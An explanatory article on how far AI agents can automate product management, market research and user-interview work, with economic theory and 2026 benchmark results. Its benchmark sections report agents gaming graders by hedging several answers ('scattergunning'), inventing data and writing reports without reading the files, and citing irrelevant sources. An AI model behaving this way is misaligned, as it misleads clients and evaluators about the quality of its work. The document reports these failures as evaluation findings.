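# Which parts of product management and market research AI can automate

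## How product and market research work divides into steps

Product management means deciding what a product should do and seeing it through to the people who will use it. Market research informs those decisions by studying customers, competitors and prices. User research, which sits between the two, looks closely at how people use a product, mostly by talking to them and watching them. Large organisations treat these as separate careers, but in a small company one person may do all three. Companies now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work, and researchers have begun to measure how well the models do each part.

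### The three occupations

O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, has no separate entry for product managers. In a 2024 copy of O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, "Product Manager" appears only as an alternate title for marketing managers. The tasks listed for them are mostly marketing and sales work, including surveying potential markets, forecasting sales, and negotiating with distributors. A few are also familiar parts of a product manager's job at a software firm, such as consulting developers about specifications and legal staff about copyright problems.

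British public bodies use the job title "product manager" and describe the role in more detail. According to the Scottish Government's *Product Manager* page, a product manager maintains the vision for the product, decides which features come first, manages the backlog (the ordered list of remaining work) and makes sure that decisions follow law and policy. The UK government's *Product manager job description template* lists framing problems as well as setting priorities. In *AI and Product Management*, Gilad, a practitioner, summarises the job as "to discover and help build and launch the right product".

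Product leaders from 16 UK departments met in 2024 to review the skills product managers need. *Updating the product manager role and skills* (Blanchard, 2025) reports the nine they chose, which include stakeholder relationship management, strategic ownership, applying user-centred insights and managing product outcomes. None of the nine is writing documents, although many tests of AI require a document as the output.

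User researchers plan and carry out studies with the people who use a service, then help the team understand what they found. According to DWP Digital's *What is a user researcher?*, about 100 of them work at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, on services such as Universal Credit, the main welfare payment. They need to know research methods, spot ethical problems and analyse findings. They also have to defend their research and persuade colleagues to accept it.

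Market research analysts are far more numerous. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Market Research Analysts* counts 941,700 jobs in 2024 for analysts and marketing specialists together. Analysts find out what products people want, who will buy them and at what price. They design surveys, gather data on consumers and competitors, analyze the data statistically, turn the results into tables and reports, and present them to clients. My Next Move's *Market Research Analysts & Marketing Specialists*, a plain-language summary built on O*NET, lists much the same tasks and adds analyzing web traffic. Of the three occupations, this one produces the most deliverables, which are finished items such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks.

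### One question, ten steps

Suppose a company sells a household budgeting app by subscription. Couples keep asking customer support for a way to see their spending together, and for now many share a password. The company has to decide whether to add shared accounts.

The product manager first finds out what the question is. "Shared accounts" could mean one login for two people, two logins with a joint budget, or view-only access for a parent monitoring a teenager's spending. The company might want the feature to attract new subscribers or to stop current ones from leaving, and a design that does one may not do the other. Once the question is provisionally settled, an analyst studies what rival apps offer and charge. A user researcher interviews a dozen couples, some of them separately, because people talk differently about money when their partner is in the room.

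The researcher reads the transcripts and notices that several people described hiding a purchase until a birthday. None of them asked for privacy, but they seem to need some. A survey then estimates how many users have the same need and what they might pay. The team sketches several designs, picks one that has a joint budget with private categories, and writes down what the engineers should build.

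The engineers then point out that the database allows only one owner per account. The lawyers want to know who keeps the records after a divorce, and the sales team wants a household price it can explain in one sentence. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, an experiment that shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. The company has to assign whole households to a version, because a couple with the feature on only one of their phones would spoil the comparison.

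| Step | Input | Output | Who judges the output | How soon anyone learns whether it was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frame the question | Support requests, company goals | A one-page brief | Head of product | Months, often only after a launch disappoints |
| Study rivals | Rival apps, price pages, reviews | A comparison with sources | Product manager | Minutes for a price; months for a view of which rival matters |
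| Interview users | A question guide, twelve couples | Recordings and transcripts | A senior researcher | Sometimes during the interview; perhaps never for a question nobody asked |
| Find the needs | Transcripts | A short list of needs, with quotations | Other researchers who read the same transcripts | Minutes for a misquotation; months for a need that few people have |
| Survey demand | A questionnaire, a sample of users | Estimates of interest and price | A statistician | Weeks after launch, when people pay or don't |
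| Generate options | Needs, survey results | A list of possible designs | The product team | Never, for the designs nobody builds |
| Choose one | Options, costs, strategy | A decision with reasons | Executives | Six months or more |
| Write requirements | The decision, design sketches | A specification | Engineers and designers | Days, once the engineers start asking questions |
| Coordinate with engineering, legal and sales | The specification, other teams' priorities | Agreed dates, terms and price | Each department | Days to months, as objections arrive |
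| Test the launch | A working feature, random groups of households | A measured difference in use and cancellations | An analyst, by a statistical rule chosen beforehand | Weeks for use; longer for cancellations |

The waiting times are rough guesses for a small software company; a carmaker would wait years. The last two columns concern verification, which means checking whether a piece of work is right, by a rule, an expert or the later outcome. Several steps have a quick check and a slow one. Anyone can open a rival's price page and see whether the analyst copied the number correctly, but whether that rival deserved the attention is something the company may learn only after launch, if at all. (Programmers can often run a test on new code within minutes, which is one reason AI took on software early.)

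The work is also less orderly than the table. For example, if the interviews show that the couples who contact support mostly want to split bills with flatmates, the team goes back to the step in the first row.

### A step or a whole job

Each row of the table is a step, meaning one piece of a job with its own input and output. A step is automated if a system takes the input and produces the output without a person doing the work in between. It is assisted if a person still does the step, with help. The two are easy to confuse because the same software can do both, even within a single row of the table. For example, Gilad welcomes AI that assists with a customer interview by taking notes and summarising it afterwards, but advises against automating the interview by letting AI conduct it, arguing that this will annoy people and miss nuance. That is one practitioner's opinion, and tests may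 overturn it.

Automating a job means automating enough of its steps, and the handoffs between them, that the employer no longer needs the person. A machine doesn't have to do everything the person did. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the example of the cash machine, which took over many of a bank teller's functions even though it couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

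Automating some steps can also make the remaining ones more valuable. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gives the example of construction. Cranes, excavators and nail guns replaced much manual labour, and a given building now takes far fewer workers, but the machines produce nothing without workers. An excavator driver's judgement matters more than that of someone with a shovel, because the driver can do more good or harm in a day.

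Autor's extreme case is what economists call an O-ring process, a chain of production in which one failed step ruins the whole. Suppose a project has ten steps and succeeds only if all ten do. If nine of them each succeed 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all nine succeed in about 39 per cent of projects. Improving the tenth step from 80 to 90 per cent then adds about 4 percentage points to the project's chance of success. If the other nine each succeed 99 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds about 9 points. So a company that automates nine steps well has more reason than before to care who does the tenth. One failed step is less likely to ruin a real project, because engineers catch mistakes in specifications and A/B tests are partly meant to catch mistakes from earlier steps.

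Workers don't necessarily gain from this. Autor adds that they benefit if they supply the tasks that machines complement, and lose if they mainly supply the tasks that machines replace. The outcome also depends on demand for the final product and on how many other people could do the remaining tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in August 2025 that employment of market research analysts would grow by 7 per cent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations, because businesses will have more data to interpret. Employment could grow that much even if analysts handed over half their present steps.

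### Routine tasks, tacit knowledge and ill-structured problems

Well before language models existed, economists had a theory of which steps a computer could take over. Autor and his co-authors called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping, calculation and much repetitive assembly work are routine. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included forming hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, and persuading and managing people. They argued that computers would replace workers in routine tasks and make workers in nonroutine tasks more productive.

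Autor and colleagues' theory fit the data they had. Using US records from 1960 to 1998, they found that routine work shrank, and nonroutine analytical and interactive work grew, fastest in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimated that the model accounted for 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

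The 2003 distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer helps much in sorting the steps for the budgeting app. Nearly every row of the table is nonroutine by that definition, and tabulating the survey answers is about the only clear exception. The paper's examples of nonroutine tasks included reading the handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic, both of which computers now do. The paper described such tasks as ones that did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation.

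The philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell" explains the "yet". He was describing tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. For example, a good interviewer hears a husband say that he and his wife are very open about money, and waits a few seconds instead of moving on. Asked later why she waited, she may only be able to say that something sounded off. Autor named the resulting obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Engineers cannot program a process that no one can spell out, and many ordinary tasks are like this, from cracking an egg into a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph.

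In 2014 Autor described how computer scientists were trying to automate tasks whose rules people cannot state. They were building machines that infer the rules from examples of people at work. Language models learn this way from enormous quantities of text, so they can write a persuasive paragraph without anyone having stated the rules for it. It is less clear whether they can also learn when to wait in an interview, because a transcript seldom records the pause or the reason for it.

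A third idea concerns the problem instead of the worker's knowledge. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, asked what makes some problems so much less definite than others. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected six conditions that people had proposed for calling a problem well structured. In plainer words:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
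2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between in a "problem space", a kind of map of the possibilities.
3. The map shows which moves lead from one state to another, including moves the solver may consider but not make.
4. Anything the solver could learn about the problem fits on this map or on another one like it.
5. Where the problem involves acting on the world, the map reflects the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
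6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is ill-structured if its goal, options or test of success are unsettled when work on it begins. Simon's example was designing a house. The architect begins without a definite test for a good house, cannot list in advance every material or shape that might come up, and learns only after construction that the roof leaks. The shared accounts problem is ill-structured for the same reasons. Nobody at the company can define the right feature at the outset. The private categories came from an interview, so they weren't among the options on the first day. Surveys are also poor predictors of what people will pay for.

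Simon thought that there was no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI would need no fundamentally new processes to handle the ill-structured ones. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed returned to this claim after forty years of further research and agreed with Simon, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. Simon also argued that well-structured problems rarely occur naturally, and that people create them by preparing ill-structured problems for a solver. Even chess, he argued, is well structured only for a single move, because over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

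This led Simon to an objection that critics of AI still raise, that the real thinking may happen while someone structures the problem, leaving the machine only the remaining steps. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, since the solver could reuse its structure for the rest, yet people still find the later ones hard. But Simon granted that much of the effort goes into the structuring. In the budgeting company, an instruction such as "compare these five apps on price, bank connections and sharing features" already contains most of the first row of the table.

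### How researchers score AI on such work

Many of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent takes an action with a tool, such as a search engine, a file editor or a program it has written, then uses the result to choose its next action, and continues until it submits its work. Researchers compare agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Someone writes those tasks beforehand, so in Simon's terms, much of the structuring is done before the agent starts.

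The simplest score, pass@1, is for tasks with a checkable answer. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on its first attempt. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every task, with independent attempts, will get at least one of three attempts right about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³), but the extra attempts help a product manager only if she can tell which one is right. She can check a rival's price, but she may be no better than the agent at choosing between three different accounts of what couples need.

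For deliverables with no single right answer, researchers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write and a grader marks against. A rubric for the study of rivals might have twenty items, such as "gives the current price of each app" and "notes which apps allow more than two users". If the items have equal weight, a report that meets fourteen of them scores 70 per cent. Rubrics make marking consistent, but they don't cover merits or blunders that the experts didn't foresee.

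Direct comparison avoids that problem. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations with 1,320 tasks that call for work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges the AI's work at least as good. It can be well above the win rate. If a model wins 35 comparisons in 100 and ties 15, its win rate is 35 per cent and its win-or-tie rate is 50 per cent, and a headline can accurately report either figure. Epoch AI calls the tasks "well-specified", and the expert judges only the deliverables, not later outcomes such as whether a recommended product sells, so the score belongs in the table's fourth column.

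With many models to rank, researchers often turn the pairwise results into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Suppose one model has an Elo rating of 1,500 and another has 1,400. The expected score for the higher-rated model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 0.64, so it should win about 64 comparisons in 100, counting a tie as half a win. A gap of 200 points gives 76, and a gap of zero gives 50. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would change nothing, because only the gap matters. A model can therefore top an Elo table even if no client would pay for its market reports, provided the other models' reports are worse.

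## Competitor analysis and market sizing

Competitor analysis is the study of which other companies serve the same customers, what they offer and what they charge. Market sizing means estimating how many customers there are and how much they might spend. Much of this work is finding facts and doing calculations, such as looking up a rival's price or multiplying a number of households by what each might pay. But someone also has to decide which firms count as rivals, guess what those firms will do next, and pick out the few facts that matter to the company. By late 2026 the best AI agents made few mistakes in finding facts and calculating, at least in tests where people had prepared the files and the question. Researchers have tested these judgments far less, and the results so far are weaker.

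### How a research agent writes a report

Several AI companies sell "deep research" agents, which write long reports with citations. A summary from Harvard says these agents split up a complex question, search hundreds of sources, reconcile conflicting evidence, and combine the findings. Suppose the budgeting company asks an agent, in a single prompt, which apps let couples share a budget, what they charge, and how large the market is.

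The agent first breaks the instruction into smaller questions and writes search queries for them. A mistake at this step is hard to spot later because the finished report will look complete. If the agent searches only for budgeting apps, it will miss the banks whose joint accounts come with spending charts, and the free spreadsheet that many couples already use. It can revise its plan after reading a few pages, but only if what it missed appears on one of those pages.

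The AI then searches the web, where many of the pages it finds will be out of date and some comparison sites earn a commission from the apps they recommend. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 95.4 per cent of the public questions but only 67.7 per cent of a new set. The new questions may be harder, or the public ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the lower score is probably the better guide to how well the model will answer a question that nobody has asked before.

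The agent also has to extract figures from the pages it reads. A price page may show "$8 a month" in large type, with a note underneath that this price applies only to people who pay for a full year upfront. Market shares often appear in charts. Muse Spark 1.2, the best model in Mercor's results, scored 87.1 per cent on new questions about charts from scientific papers. If a report relied on ten chart readings of that difficulty, and the errors were independent, all ten would be right about a quarter of the time.

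Sources then disagree. One site gives an app 2 million users and another gives it 5 million downloads, and both may be right, since people download apps that they never open. The agent has to choose a figure, or explain the difference, before it calculates anything. A simple market estimate looks like this:

market size = number of possible buyers × share who would buy × yearly price

Suppose a country has 8 million couples who live together, a quarter of them would buy a shared plan, and the plan costs $40 a year. The market is 8 million × 0.25 × $40, or $80 million. Now suppose the agent finds a survey that counts people instead of couples. It multiplies 4 million people by $40 and reports $160 million, although each couple needs only one plan. The second report would look just as careful as the first. (Consultants call the whole of such a market the total addressable market, and the part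 that a particular company could serve the serviceable market. Confusing the two is another way to get a figure that is several times too large.)

Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches citations. A cited page may not exist, or it may not contain the figure. It may also have copied the figure from somewhere else, so that five citations lead back to one press release. *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks, scores citations separately from report quality because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. A reviewer who checks only the cited sentences can still miss the report's weakest claim, because the agent may have left it uncited.

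### Calculating from a folder of files

*APEX-Agents* tests the later stages of this process, which are reading, reconciling and calculating. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI models and sells the resulting data. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) put experienced consultants, bankers and lawyers into teams. Each team spent five to ten days on an imaginary project, with one member playing the client. The teams sent emails, did research, and made spreadsheets and slide decks. In one project, consultants help a wellness company choose which foreign markets to enter.

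APEX-Agents tests agents in 33 "worlds", each made up of the files that a team left behind, with an average of 166 files per world. The agent can use email, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets, documents and code. It has no web search, so that it gets the same information whoever runs the test, and APEX-Agents therefore does not test how well agents find things online.

The original benchmark has 480 tasks, including 160 for consultants. Of the consulting tasks, 26 involve benchmarking or competitive analysis, 14 involve market sizing, and only 5 are strategy recommendations. The experts estimated that a consulting task would take a professional 1.69 hours on average. Other experts then did 96 tasks from all three jobs, without having seen them before, and took 1.37 hours on average. Vidgen and colleagues don't report a pass rate for those experts, so there is no human score to compare with the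 agents' scores.

Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* gives a sample task. A company called Brightpath has a chart of estimated market shares and a file of data on its customer segments. The agent must send back a short message with three results:

1. the revenue Brightpath could earn from small and medium-sized accounting firms if it reached its target share of them;
2. the difference in percentage points between its target share and its actual share of large consulting firms, rounded down to a whole number;
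3. the revenue gap for mid-sized IT services firms, to the nearest dollar.

An agent that answers 4.8 to the second item gets it wrong, because the rubric has 4. Two correct results out of three earn partial credit in the mean score, but pass@1 requires all three. The task is a strict test of whether the agent can find the right cells and follow instructions. It doesn't test whether Brightpath's target makes sense or whether accountants are worth pursuing, because someone at Brightpath has apparently already decided both.

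In January 2026 the best agent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0 per cent of all tasks on its first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on the consulting tasks, completing 22.7 per cent. Agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0 per cent of all tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent solved more than 13.4 per cent all eight times. Every agent scored zero on at least 40 per cent of its runs, partly because many tasks had only one or two criteria.

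A language model did the marking, and Vidgen and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on 747 items. The two agreed 98.5 per cent of the time, so marking errors can't explain much of the low score.

### Version 1.1 and the newest scores

Scores rose quickly in the first half of 2026, but some of the rise was spurious. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early July models were found giving several answers to a question that had only one, which it calls scattergunning. On the Brightpath task, for example, an agent might write that the difference is 4 points if one rounds down and 5 if one rounds to the nearest whole number. The rubric checked only whether the right answer appeared, so an agent that hedged this way could pass even though a client would have to work out which answer to use.

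In version 1.1, released on 8 September, Mercor gives no credit for hedged items and tells agents this beforehand. Mercor also halved the benchmark to 80 tasks per job and had experts audit the tasks three times to make sure each has one right answer. Where a task was ambiguous, Mercor added the missing detail to an email, spreadsheet or other document for the agent to find. It also replaced the marking model and repaired some of the software tools.

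| When, in 2026 | Version | Best agent on the consulting tasks | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Original | GPT-5.2 | 22.7% |
| June | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.5% |
| September | 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% |
| Late November | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% |

The clearer tasks raised scores overall and the penalty for hedging lowered some, so the table should not be read as one continuous rise. Gemini 3.5 Flash led the consulting tasks in June with 55.5 per cent, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), but scored 19.7 per cent on them under version 1.1. Hedging is a likely reason, since the penalty lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 per cent.

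January's 24.0 per cent and September's 80.0 per cent are also hard to compare because the January figure covers all three jobs and the September one covers only consulting. It is safer to compare scores within a version. On the original tasks, the best overall score rose from 24.0 per cent to the 43.5 per cent that Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That is lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash's average across the three jobs in June, presumably because Mercor had removed the scores of models that hedged. On version 1.1, the best agent failed 20 per cent of consulting tasks in September and under 5 per cent in late November.

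The newest figure comes from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, which lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 95.3 per cent on the consulting tasks. Google announced the model on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The leaderboard doesn't label the metric, but it is very probably pass@1, because 95.3 per cent is 305 passes in 320 attempts, and four runs of 80 tasks would give 320 attempts. Consulting had the lowest top score of the three jobs in January but now has the highest, ahead of investment banking at 86.9 per cent and law at 76.7 per cent.

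The 95.3 per cent is limited evidence that an agent can write a competitor report, because only 4 of the 80 consulting tasks require the agent to produce a file. The rest need only a message like the one about Brightpath, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. Mercor has also published the tasks with correct answers. Its terms forbid training on them, but scores could still drop on new tasks, as they did on BrowseComp. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs its own version of APEX-Agents across the three jobs, and the best score there is 59.1 per cent, for Qwen4 Max. A company comparing agents therefore needs to check which version each score comes from.

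### Traps and false citations

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) set tasks closer to a consultant's report. In May 2026 they gave 42 consultant-written prompts to three agents: Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most prompts contained a trap, a detail that makes the obvious answer wrong.

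Consultants made about 14 yes-or-no checks on each of the 126 responses, then scored it from 0 to 3 on five qualities: accuracy of the data, reasoning, relevance, correct calculations, and format. A response was acceptable if it passed at least 80 per cent of the checks and averaged at least 2.5 on the qualities, with no zeros. Of Gemini's responses, 21.4 per cent were acceptable, compared with 9.5 per cent of those from each of the other systems.

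Asthana and colleagues withdrew this version later in May to add more data. In the expanded version, with 70 prompts and 210 responses, o3 came first at 15.7 per cent, and Claude and Gemini each had 12.9 per cent. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and Gemini's early lead probably was too. Both versions tested the same three agents, so there are no results for newer models such as Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Given how fast the APEX-Agents scores rose, the acceptance rates are likely to be out of date, though newer models may still make the same kinds of mistake.

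One prompt is a market-sizing problem. An Indian maker of car parts wants a tenth of the EU market within five years and asks for a yes or no. A note in one of its spreadsheets says that it will only export, so it won't build a factory in Europe or join with a local firm. The consultant's solution goes as follows:

- The market will be worth about 43,500 crore rupees in 2031 (a crore is ten million), so the target is 4,350 crore.
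- Carmakers buy about 80 per cent of the parts, and they have long contracts with their present suppliers. An exporter might win 5 per cent of that business, or 1,750 crore.
- The remaining 20 per cent is spare parts. An aggressive exporter might win 15 per cent of that, or 1,300 crore.
- The total is at most 3,050 crore, so the answer is no.

An agent that overlooked the note and assumed a factory would probably answer yes. Checking whether it read the note is easy, but the answer also depends on the shares of 5 and 15 per cent, which are the consultant's judgements. The firm would reach its target if it could win about 9 per cent of the carmakers' business. The spreadsheet wouldn't help anyone judge whether it could, but a consultant who knew a purchasing manager at one of those carmakers might have an opinion.

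Another trap is in benchmarking, or comparing a company with others in its industry. A telecom company's calls take 6.8 minutes on average, and a slide deck puts the top quarter of the industry at 5.5. According to a footnote in another file, the 5.5 leaves out complex calls and some training time, and the true figure is 6.2, so the gap is 0.6 minutes instead of 1.3. The same problem comes up whenever two companies define a number differently, as with "users" and "downloads".

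Asthana and colleagues report that several agents fell for a trap in a task about shipping costs. A clothing company must choose between a fixed contract at $9.9 million and a market rate that varies with the price of fuel. A policy file contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton but requires the agent to look up the current price. The market rate comes to $8.19 million with the placeholder, but at $620 a ton it comes to $9.97 million, which makes the fixed contract slightly cheaper. Using the placeholder is clearly an error, but the "correct" decision depends on when the agent looks up the price. The two options cost the same at about $611 a ton, and Asthana and colleagues put the mid-2026 price at around $600 to $650, so an agent that followed the policy when fuel was below $611 would choose the market rate.

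A language model sorted the consultants' written comments into categories to count the mistakes. It found errors that spread from one calculation to the next in 96 of the 210 responses, invented data in 81, and a missed trap in 47. These counts are rough, because a simpler program that sorted the same comments agreed with the model only about a third of the time. The consultants' own scores also suggest that the agents mostly understood what the client wanted but often got the numbers wrong. About 76 per cent of responses scored at least 2 for relevance, but only 43 per cent did for executing calculations correctly.

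Invented data and failure to open the files often occurred together. The language model tagged 48 of Claude's 70 responses as containing invented data and 27 as written without reading the files. For o3, the counts were 17 and 3. An agent that can't open a spreadsheet should stop and report the problem, but Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote a plausible report instead.

Some false citations were hard to catch. For a report on delivery riders in India, Claude cited a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component and two programming questions about reading data files. All three links worked, so a program that only checks for broken links would not have caught them. The reviewers in this study opened the source behind each citation that a check depended on. They confirmed that the page was the one the agent had named, that it supported the specific claim, and that the client had allowed its use. This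 takes time, but a company that skips it may get a polished report that includes an invented market share.

Of the 59 responses that passed at least 80 per cent of the factual checks, only 29 were acceptable once the consultants had scored their quality.

### Which rivals, which facts and what next

Even the trap tasks leave an agent little to decide. In the telecom task, the agent has to rank the company's problems and make recommendations, but the prompt already contains the main recommendation. It requires the report to end with a sentence that begins "Top Priority: Implement AI-powered call routing and real-time coaching".

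*DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from a more natural source, requests that people sent to the research agent of Perplexity, an AI search company. The tasks call for open-ended reports that can be graded using experts' rubrics. The researchers removed identifying details from the requests and rewrote them to be "well-specified" and "bounded". They needed clear requests to score the reports fairly, but the rewriting removes the vagueness that an analyst has to deal with. A product manager who asks "who are we up against?" may be vague because she doesn't yet know whether the new feature competes with other apps or with banks.

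Agents score lower on open-ended reports than on tasks with fixed answers. DeepResearch Bench II contains 130 research briefs, each based on a published review article. The agent isn't allowed to read the article and gets credit for rediscovering its findings. In Mercor's results, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scores 56.1 per cent. The newer Opus 5.5, which led the consulting tasks in September, scores 53.3 per cent, the same as the older Sonnet 4.6. Progress on calculating from files doesn't seem to have carried over to open-ended reports. The scoring may be part of the reason, because a report gets no credit for a good finding that the review left out.

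A rubric can likewise test the choice of rivals only if an expert has already made that choice. For the budgeting company, a useful definition of a rival is whatever couples would use if the app disappeared. Some would switch to another app, some would open a joint bank account, and many would go back to a spreadsheet. An agent can list all of these, but to rank them it needs to know why customers leave, which it can't learn from rivals' websites.

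Predictions of a rival's next move are harder to test, because the outcome is known only months later. The closest evidence comes from finance. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and Mensah, 2026) compared investment reports from leading research agents with reports from financial professionals. The agents' reports were less rigorous, their forecasts and valuations were less accurate, and their claims were harder to verify. Forecasting a company's earnings differs from predicting a price cut, but both require a view of what managers will do under pressure. Investment analysts also have regular published accounts to work from, while a small private rival may publish nothing.

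Much of the important information is in a company's own files rather than on the web. On questions that need both sources, agents have found and summarised documents competently, but have often missed the most valuable insights or supported their claims with irrelevant evidence. For example, an agent might describe six rival apps accurately but overlook a support log entry about customers who left because their bank had started offering the same charts.

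Agents vary widely in how often they look for such information. In APEX-Agents 1.1, the instructions tell the agent that emails and other files may contain details it needs. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1 per cent of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15 per cent. When Kimi K3 did search, its results improved more than any other model's. Searching more often could fix much of this, and the newest scores suggest that some models already do. But the missing details in these tasks are mostly conventions, such as whether to use a mean or a median, and Mercor made sure that the files contained them.

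Vidgen and colleagues asked 77 management consultants how they spend their time. Research and quantitative analysis took about 12 per cent of their working hours, while meetings and other communication took 33 per cent. Some of that communication is surely wasted time, but some of it gives consultants information that nobody has written down. A sales manager might tell them which rival keeps winning the deals, for example, or they might learn that the chief executive will never agree to a free version.

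## Interviewing users and finding their needs in what they say

Customers also know things that nobody has written down, which user researchers learn by asking. Language models can now do much of the two main steps, interviewing people and working out from their answers what they need. In short text interviews, models do about as well as trained human interviewers working under the same limits, though not as well as the best. A model trained on analysts' past work can write statements of customer needs that other analysts accept at least as often as those written by their colleagues. Researchers have tested models much less on the surrounding work, such as deciding whom to interview and noticing that the company has asked the wrong question.

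### How an AI interviewer works

An AI interviewer is a language model that questions real people, by text or voice, and writes each question after reading the previous answer. (A model that plays the customer instead is called a synthetic respondent.) Whoever sets up an AI interviewer has to supply a topic guide, a rule for follow-up questions and a rule for stopping.

Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, describe an early one, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to ask Americans with savings why they owned no shares. Its guide has four topics and a set number of questions for each:

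1. the person's main reasons (an opening question and five follow-ups);
2. barriers to investing (five questions);
3. an imagined future in which the person does invest (three questions);
4. what would have to change (two questions).

One copy of the model checks that each answer fits the conversation, a second writes follow-up questions, a third introduces the next topic, and a fourth keeps a running summary for the others. Follow-ups must be open and neutral, and the model should try a new angle if the conversation becomes repetitive. The interview ends when the questions run out. The last two questions are fixed, and one of them is about anything the conversation has missed.

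That rule is predictable but clumsy. In an interview for the budgeting app, it could make the model change the subject just after a husband mentioned hiding a purchase, or press his wife for a fifth reason when she had only three. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) gives the model more discretion, using a single copy of GPT-4o and one long instruction that allows up to about 30 questions. The model should let people raise their own topics, ask for particular events instead of generalisations, and never suggest an answer. When it judges that it has covered the guide, or that the person wants to stop, it writes a short code that makes the software close the chat.

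A model that decides when to ask follow-up questions can also ask too many. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had written and tested instructions for GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. With GPT-5, their interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Better instructions might have fixed this, but a company that upgrades its model should test the interviewer again before using it with customers.

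Anthropic (2025) has built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that covers the whole interview process. Anthropic's model Claude drafts an interview plan from the research goal, and human researchers edit the plan. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes and helps a researcher analyse the transcripts. In its first test, the tool interviewed 1,250 professionals about using AI at work, which would take one person more than 200 working days at six interviews a day.

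### Comparisons with survey boxes and human interviewers

The cheapest alternative to an interview is an open-ended survey question. Chopra and Haaland compared the two by setting the first answer in each of their 395 interviews against the whole interview. On average, the first answer contained 2.3 of the reasons on their list, and the full interview contained 5.9. At first, 4.3 per cent of people mentioned distrust of markets or financial institutions, but 29.0 per cent had mentioned it by the end. Many people first said they had too little money, and only later explained that they were afraid of losing what they had.

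This comparison favours the interview because it compares eighteen questions with one. Geiecke and Jaravel ran a fairer test, randomly assigning 466 Americans to either an AI interview about what makes life meaningful or three text boxes on the same subject. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average, and the other group wrote 190. Two doctoral students in sociology then independently compared 20 pairs of responses. They found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgements and the text boxes more informative in only one.

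Some of that gain may come from asking people again, whatever the question. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 399 people and three chatbots. Two used language models to adapt their questions, and the third asked the same follow-ups whatever people wrote. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, people were more satisfied with the language models but didn't give richer answers. However, a registry entry for later work by Chopra and Haaland (2025) reports that AI interviews outperform standard open-ended questions, and lists a comparison group of 384 people who answered six fixed questions. Newer models may be better at follow-ups than those Cuevas and colleagues used, but it isn't safe to assume that an adaptive question is worth much more than a good fixed one.

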